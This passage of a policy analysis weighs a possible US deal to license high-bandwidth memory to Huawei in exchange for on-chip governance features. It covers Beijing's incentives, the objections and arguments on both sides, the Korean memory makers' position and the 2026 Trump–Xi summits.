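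Some of Huawei's customers would not want a chip subject to foreign oversight. Beijing could solve this by giving government and military users chips with Chinese memory and leaving the registered ones to commercial cloud companies, much as it kept the H20 out of government work. This split would make the deal easier for Beijing to accept but less useful to Washington, because the deal would not cover the chips that worry American officials most.

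CXMT would lose HBM orders that it needs for practice, but foreign equipment matters much more to it, and Washington may tighten its rules on that equipment. The proposed MATCH Act would press allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to adopt American limits on selling chipmaking machines to China, including the deep ultraviolet lithography machines that CXMT relies on. The Korea Times reported in September that the Senate had added the act to the annual defence bill, which improved its chances.

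Beijing might therefore prefer a promise of no new equipment controls to a delivery of HBM stacks, because a machine can help make memory for years. That would be a worse deal for Washington, because China's HBM supply would grow faster and inspectors would have no imported stacks to count.

The Chinese state would get more computing power from its own chip industry, but it would depend on a licence that BIS can revoke. Rhodium Group describes Beijing's core security principle as never leaving the country's security and economic stability at the mercy of its main rival. Washington's reversals over the H20 in 2025 must have reinforced that principle.

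Beijing could also wait. Rhodium Group points out that if Washington loosens its controls whenever Chinese products catch up, supporting domestic chipmakers brings Beijing both better products and looser controls. By the same logic, Beijing could turn down memory with conditions in 2027 and hope for memory without them once CXMT improves. Waiting would mean perhaps two years of scarce HBM. Whether that is worthwhile depends mainly on how fast CXMT's yields rise, which Beijing knows much more about than Washington does.

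The Communist Party holds a major leadership congress in 2027, which gives Xi a domestic reason to avoid a quarrel. Hindustan Times reports that Beijing has held back its retaliation against the November chip rule partly for this reason. On this evidence, Beijing would probably agree to a quota and to some reporting of how Huawei used the memory, but it would be much harder to persuade to accept remote checks run by Americans.

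### The American case against

The most obvious objection is that the memory would help Huawei. RANE expected looser HBM controls to let Chinese companies build more advanced chips and compete globally in AI hardware. The American debate has so far been mostly about what to sell to Huawei's customers, but this trade would supply Huawei itself.

Rhodium Group distinguishes between two kinds of control. "Foundational" controls, such as those on chipmaking equipment, limit what China can manufacture, while "transactional" ones, such as the brief curbs on chip-design software in 2025, are meant to be traded away. Rhodium Group doesn't classify the HBM ban, but it fits better with the equipment controls because it limits how many good AI chips Huawei can make. Someone who accepts the distinction would say that Washington should not bargain with HBM at all.

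Supporters can reply that Washington would choose the amount, and that a quota of a million stacks would barely change the balance with Nvidia. That is a good argument for a trial but a weaker one for a full agreement, because Huawei would have little reason to put features on every Ascend chip, including those with no foreign memory, in return for so small a quota. To get more information, Washington would have to give China more computing power.

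A second objection is that if the deal collapsed, the chips would keep working for years, while Huawei could switch off the governance features with a firmware update. Washington would keep the records it had already collected, but this only partly answers the objection, because the records would go out of date as owners moved the chips. The safest course is to make each instalment of the deal worthwhile on its own, so that Washington never depends on promises about later years.

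Critics of the H200 sales would also doubt that BIS could tell how China used the chips. According to the Fudan article, Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warned that BIS struggles to verify how chips are used once they reach a competitor, and that the sales could speed up China's military modernisation. Governance features would partly address these concerns, because Washington would learn roughly where the registered chips were. But the identity and location checks that Huawei could provide in 2027 would not show whether a chip in a commercial data centre was doing military work.

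Trading HBM could also set a bad precedent. After Washington agreed in 2025 to take a share of Nvidia's and AMD's chip revenue from China, critics quoted by RANE said that other industries would seek similar deals and that security would come second. A trade for governance features is easier to defend because Washington would get security information rather than money. But once HBM was open to negotiation, Beijing could offer to buy more American farm goods instead of accepting the features. President Trump, who asked Xi for such purchases in November, might prefer that.

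### The American case for

Supporters would say that Washington should sell in 2027, before CXMT's expansion makes foreign memory worth much less to Huawei.

Opponents of the trade can reasonably reply that Washington should slow CXMT down instead. If the MATCH Act passed and allies complied, foreign HBM would stay valuable for longer and Washington would have no need to hurry. But the bill is likely a "pretty big red line" for China, according to Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. When Washington extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies in September 2025, Beijing responded within weeks with sweeping controls on rare earths, and both sides then shelved their measures. Tighter equipment controls would increase Huawei's demand for foreign HBM but make Beijing less willing to negotiate over it.

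Supporters can also argue that Washington has no other leverage over Chinese-made chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, but it covers only chips under American export controls. TrendForce expects foreign suppliers to have only about a fifth of the Chinese AI server market this year, so even a perfect system for tracking legally sold American chips would miss most new AI chips in China.

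That argument is a little too strong. Satellites and intelligence agencies can find large data centres without anyone's permission, and Washington could offer Beijing something other than memory in return for inspections. But memory has an advantage over other incentives because it ends up inside the chip and inspectors can count it.

American officials have also been lukewarm about on-chip features for American chips. In mid-2025, Rhodium Group noted that amendments to the Chip Security Act were moving it towards physical audits, which David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, favoured over tracking built into the chip. Chinese negotiators would surely notice that Washington was asking Huawei for something it had hesitated to require of Nvidia. If Washington also required these features on American exports, the request would look less like a special burden on China.

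### Selling finished chips instead

Many people who favour looser controls would rather sell China finished American chips than HBM. In 2025, Trump administration officials defended sales of Nvidia's H20 by arguing that if Nvidia stayed out of China, Huawei would have the market to itself and would use the income to improve its chips and export them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, chiefly Nvidia's software. Selling China HBM for its own chips would work against this plan.

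Rhodium Group doubted the plan from the start. It expected Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's chips for immediate needs while still investing in Huawei's, in case of another American ban. Huawei was also reportedly working on software that would let programs written for Nvidia chips run on its Ascend chips. The small H200 orders since then have supported much of that scepticism. Beijing itself has limited purchases, so American willingness to sell isn't enough to keep China dependent.

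Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. Trump has suggested that the US could sell China Blackwell, the H200's successor, in two or three years, once it is no longer the most advanced chip. An administration that mainly wants revenue and market share may well do better selling finished chips than memory, but those sales would give Washington no information about Ascend chips.

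### Whether hardware is worth bargaining with

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues instead that governments overrate hardware, for three reasons. Smugglers get chips past the controls, better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, and the benefits of AI increasingly depend on how widely people use it, often through smaller models. Its main example is DeepSeek, which built a highly competitive model cheaply despite limited hardware. Chatham House would combine several controls, such as limits on training power and checks on who can use advanced systems through the cloud.

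If hardware matters less than Washington thinks, China will concede less for HBM, but Washington will also lose less by selling it. That would be a reason to expect a smaller bargain, with fewer governance features exchanged for less memory.

The prices Chinese buyers pay for smuggled HBM also suggest that hardware still matters to them. Widespread use of AI takes a lot of hardware, and Rhodium Group notes that models that reason at length before answering need large amounts of computing power to serve a whole economy. Running these models depends heavily on memory bandwidth, so the shift from building models to using them makes HBM more valuable. Chatham House's cloud checks would work for American providers but could not reach a Chinese company running Chinese models on Ascend chips in its own data centre.

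### Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron

The memory makers would have to be willing to sell, since a BIS licence permits a sale but does not require one. Their views on selling HBM to China again are not public, so most of what follows is inferred from their commercial position.

The memory makers already have more orders than they can fill. A quota of four million stacks a year, at the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI assumes, would be worth about $360 million a quarter. Bernstein estimated that Samsung and SK Hynix together sold $16.3 billion of HBM in the third quarter of 2026, so the quota would add about 2%. Even at three times that price, it would add less than 7%.

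Losing Chinese sales therefore matters little to the memory makers at present. It could matter more if the AI boom slowed, or if the leading buyers moved to HBM4 and left factories with spare capacity for HBM3E. Samsung probably has more interest than SK Hynix in regaining those sales, because it sold Chinese companies millions of stacks before the ban.

The Korean companies also have to consider competition from CXMT. The Korea Herald's *Trump-Xi talks leave Korean chipmakers facing tough trade-offs* described the trade-off in May, when analysts expected Washington to relax some equipment controls. Korean toolmakers would gain from that, but Cho Yeon-joo of NH Investment & Securities said Chinese access to the lithography machines used for advanced DRAM would be bad for Korea's memory makers. Park Jae-geun, a professor at Hanyang University, thought the direct threat would stay limited unless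 China also got extreme ultraviolet machines, which he considered unlikely.

If Washington relaxes its export controls, the Korean memory makers should prefer that it allow sales of HBM rather than chipmaking equipment. Imported HBM would take orders away from CXMT, their competitor, while better tools would strengthen it. A small HBM quota would make little difference, though.

But the companies would risk offending Nvidia and the members of Congress who already object to using scarce HBM in chips for China. Samsung and SK Hynix also need Washington's goodwill because their factories in China depend on American permission to import advanced equipment. According to Rhodium Group, BIS was preparing to withdraw that permission in 2025. The companies would probably agree to supply Huawei if the White House asked them to, but they have little reason to lobby for it.

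Micron is the least likely supplier. It is the smallest of the three in HBM, it would face the strongest criticism in Washington as an American company supplying Huawei, and Beijing has already declared its products a security risk. The exchange would probably be a deal between Washington and Beijing that relied on South Korean companies. Seoul would want stable relations with both governments. South Korea's exports to China rose 62.5% in the year to April, led by semiconductors.

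### The 2026 summits and the AI dialogue

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. None of the published accounts of those meetings mentions HBM or governance features.

Before the Beijing summit in May, analysts expected the two sides to discuss chipmaking equipment and the H200, but the results were mainly about trade. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the May and September meetings together produced trade and investment bodies, a plan for tariff cuts, better communication on AI risks and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027.

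Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed the AI dialogue in New York in September, and the two presidents confirmed it in Washington a few days later. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls had not come up in New York and that the American side had taken national-security controls "off the table" in that week's trade talks. His statement presumably covers the HBM ban, since BIS justified it on national-security grounds.

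The dialogue's subjects are narrow and don't require anyone to know where China's chips are. Its Shenzhen session was to cover methods of testing AI models and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi* reports that, as of 17 November, the channel was not yet working and senior officials were mostly contacting one another directly.

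On 16 November, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department published its rule on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. SMIC's shares rose by as much as 9%, apparently because investors expected Chinese chipmakers to benefit. At the summit on 19 November, neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned chips, according to CNA. The two sides may have discussed them in private. Outlook India's *A New AI Dialogue, An Old Chip War* had noted the week before that neither side had published a detailed agenda.

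Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The promise is significant, but no feature on an Ascend chip could show whether China was keeping it. The two governments have so far chosen commitments that don't require verifying hardware. Demand for governance features would be much greater if they were negotiating a limit on large training runs, but there is no sign that they are. Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

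The American side is also divided. The Treasury has led the AI talks, while BIS, which would license the memory, belongs to the Commerce Department. Bessent has publicly criticised Commerce for moving too slowly to restrict certain Nvidia chips. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Beijing sees the infighting and doesn't know whom to talk to. She also thought a scandal over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China had reduced the chances of talks on AI safety.

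Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December and are expected to discuss trade, AI regulation and Taiwan, among other topics, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026). The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January, the month the trade truce expires. Guo expects Trump to have less room to keep his promises to Beijing. A Democratic Congress could also write the HBM ban into law, and Chinese negotiators would have to allow for that before Huawei redesigned its chips.
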